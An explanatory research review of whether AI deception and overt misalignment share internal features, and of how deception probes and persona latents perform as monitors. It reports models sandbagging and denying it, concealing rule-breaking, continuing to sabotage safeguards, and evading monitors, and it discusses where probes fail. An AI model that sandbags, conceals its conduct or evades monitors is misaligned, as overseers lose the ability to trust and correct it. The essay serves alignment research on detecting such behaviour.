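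### Fiction, satire and quoted villains

Harmless writing, such as fiction or comedy, could cause many of the false alarms. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent activates on quotes from villains, and its sarcasm latents activate on satire and fiction. In chat logs, the three main sarcasm latents are most active when a user tells the assistant to be sarcastic.

These examples show where the features are most active, which isn't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate. But even a low rate could be a problem. If 2% of conversations involved a nasty fictional character and the latent crossed the alarm threshold in half of them, fiction alone would produce false alarms in 1% of conversations.

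A deception probe may not avoid the problem. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that had learned to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be deceptive. It flagged many innocent pieces of fiction, and they suspect the direction it used may not be directly related to strategic deception.

The probe also flagged an honest answer as deceptive. A model was playing a Boeing spokesperson, with instructions that favoured protecting the company's reputation, when it truthfully answered an airline executive who asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. A probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

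Better training examples may reduce these errors. When Natarajan and colleagues made probes for harmless behaviours such as joking and role-play, the scores from these probes formed a separate group from those of the deception probes. This suggests that the model's activations contain information that could help distinguish fiction from deceit. But a persona feature found using examples of open malice wouldn't necessarily capture this distinction, because a villain in a story and a villainous assistant may activate it in the same way.

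### The best case for pessimism if the features are separate

If strategic deception and overt misalignment instead use different features, a pessimist could say that the shared-axis argument, in which good and bad traits lie on one internal axis, covers only cartoonish misalignment. A model could be dishonest without resembling the comic-book villain that the toxic persona latent produces, so making it less villainous might do little to make it truthful.

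The cheating GPT-4o model supports this view because it became more deceptive without becoming openly malicious. Anthropic's cover-up cases also fit, since the active features mostly concerned concealment and rule-breaking.

Training data don't have to be absurd to cause emergent misalignment, though. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment on average than obviously wrong advice, some of which was as extreme as telling people never to see a doctor. The villainous behaviour can therefore be a symptom of fairly ordinary training errors, which makes it more useful as a warning even if it doesn't resemble the misalignment people fear most.

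Shi and colleagues defend a practical version of the pessimistic view. They think developers can reduce behavioural deception by changing the training signals and improving calibration, but that reducing strategic deception requires constraining the model's objectives, limiting its awareness of its situation and detecting when its goals diverge. They also expect the training distribution to limit how much the risk from behavioural deception grows, while only the model's capabilities limit the risk from strategic deception.

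But Shi and colleagues also note that one false statement can have both causes, so finding separate features would not by itself show that the behaviours are independent. The pessimist's conclusion could fail in three ways.

### Deception may have its own detectable features

If deception has its own internal signal, a developer doesn't need a toxic persona latent to detect it. GPT-4o's deception latent and the concealment features in Mythos Preview make a separate signal plausible. Amplifying some of Claude's transgression features often suppressed misconduct, so these features may not simply cause it, but detection only requires that they be active when the model is deceiving and inactive otherwise.

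The best evidence comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who tested their probes on 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Every probe distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. The models may have given these answers out of habit, so this isn't a test of strategic deception, but it does show that a lie detector can work on answers that have little to do with overt misalignment.

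Detection of sabotage also kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off at about 153,000 examples. This is encouraging for developers who would have to build a deception detector without help from persona features.

Natarajan and colleagues are more doubtful about a single detector for all deception. Their original probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689 across ten data sets on Gemma 2 9B. The best general-purpose replacement reached 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each data set gave 0.797. They conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception concern them and build probes for those.

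The 0.797 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing how well they performed on the same data. In a fairer test, they created data for 16 known types of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12. But the types weren't entirely separate, since probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. A modest number of detectors might therefore cover many kinds of deception.

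This is a good argument against the view that separate features would make deception undetectable. It gives less support to the optimistic reading of emergent misalignment, that good behaviour in one area might spread to others. If honesty and kindness needed separate detectors, they might also need separate training.

### A persona may change how often a model deceives

A persona could make deception more likely without being active during the deception. For example, a trait might make a model more willing to break a rule when it gets stuck, and other features might then help it hide what it did. Researchers who measured features only during the concealment would wrongly conclude that the trait was irrelevant, even though changing it would affect how often cover-ups happen.

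Earlier results show that this kind of separation can occur. In Qwen, activation along the task badness direction rose before cheating and had mostly faded by the end of the run. In Mythos Preview, persona vectors for rigour made destructive actions less likely. Neither experiment measured how often a model lied, but both suggest that the features that influence a decision may differ from those active when the model carries it out or explains it afterwards.

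It is less clear whether the toxic persona has this kind of influence. Adding its latent to GPT-4o increased oversight sabotage and invented facts, but not tool deception. Wang and colleagues added the direction at every token, so these results don't separate its effect on the decision from its effect on the answer. In the model with an evil trigger, the evil persona vector was active while the model behaved badly, which fits a persona that affects the behavior as it happens better than one that only influences the choice beforehand.

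If a persona influences whether a model deceives, knowing this would help more with preventing deception than with catching individual lies. A developer could try to train the model away from that persona and then check whether it deceives less often.

### Training may change both together

Training can change features together even when they aren't the same. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it further on good examples. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Correct health advice, an unrelated subject, reduced the rate to 0.5% in a similarly short training run.

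Every kind of misbehaviour on a broader set of tests also became less common, although some hadn't returned to their original levels. This is probably the best support for optimism, because retraining on a small amount of good behaviour in one area improved behaviour in several others. But the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Its general behaviour had improved more than its specific habit of writing insecure code. If deception is also a specific habit, friendlier answers would be poor evidence that retraining had removed it.

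Wang and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean light fine-tuning can correct every kind of misalignment. Reward hacking is one reason for caution, since a repair that works on a villainous persona might not work on a model that learned to deceive because deception was rewarded.

Results from a large commercial model are consistent with overt misalignment and deception improving together. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview was less than half as likely to cooperate with misuse in Anthropic's adversarial tests, and behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. However, Anthropic adjusted the training several times with incidents of concealment and other reckless behaviour in mind, so separate efforts could have produced the two improvements.

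However, when external evaluators began a transcript with the model already sabotaging its safeguards, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Anthropic also tested an early version for 24 hours before allowing its use in internal agentic tools, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which became apparent only during monitored internal use. A fall in measured deception may therefore partly reflect which situations the tests include.

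Progress was also uneven in GPT-6 Astra, which broke fewer rules than its predecessor but was better at evading monitors when told to. The better evasion is a change in ability, so it doesn't show that Astra is more willing to deceive. But a developer who knew only that its visible conduct had improved could easily have expected it to be easier to monitor too.

### When the model sees nothing wrong

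Some misaligned models might not carry a deception signal at all, as Haralambiev argues of models that sincerely regard their harmful conduct as good.

A probe may also fail because the model doesn't know about its own misconduct. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that its creators had trained to underperform on maths and deny having this goal. The probe distinguished its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after the researchers added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. They think the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the evidence.

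Monitoring features that represent values may not reliably detect misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues on a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the ordinary assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it was strongly active for phishing. A monitor designed to flag a model acting against its own preferences would therefore miss phishing by the evil persona.

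The same paper cites Lampinen and colleagues for evidence that a direction for truth and falsehood also depends on the persona. This seems to conflict with von Klinski and colleagues, who could still distinguish true answers from false ones while Llama played characters such as a flat-earther. Different probes may measure different properties, so a change in one truth direction doesn't show that the model no longer represents what is true.

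A model can also endorse a harmful goal and still lie about it. If it expects people to stop it, it may claim to have done nothing unusual while representing that claim as false. A lie detector could then work even though the model had no internal conflict about the goal. Anthropic's examples from Mythos Preview are mildly encouraging because the model often represented unwanted actions as violations while taking them.

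A model that believes its harmful advice and has no reason to hide anything is hard to catch. Its answers might sound expert and contain no deliberate falsehood, so neither a user nor a lie detector would detect a problem. Monitoring a persona feature might work better. The toxic persona latent's activation rose in GPT-4o after training on subtly wrong health advice, though this doesn't show that the model believed the advice.
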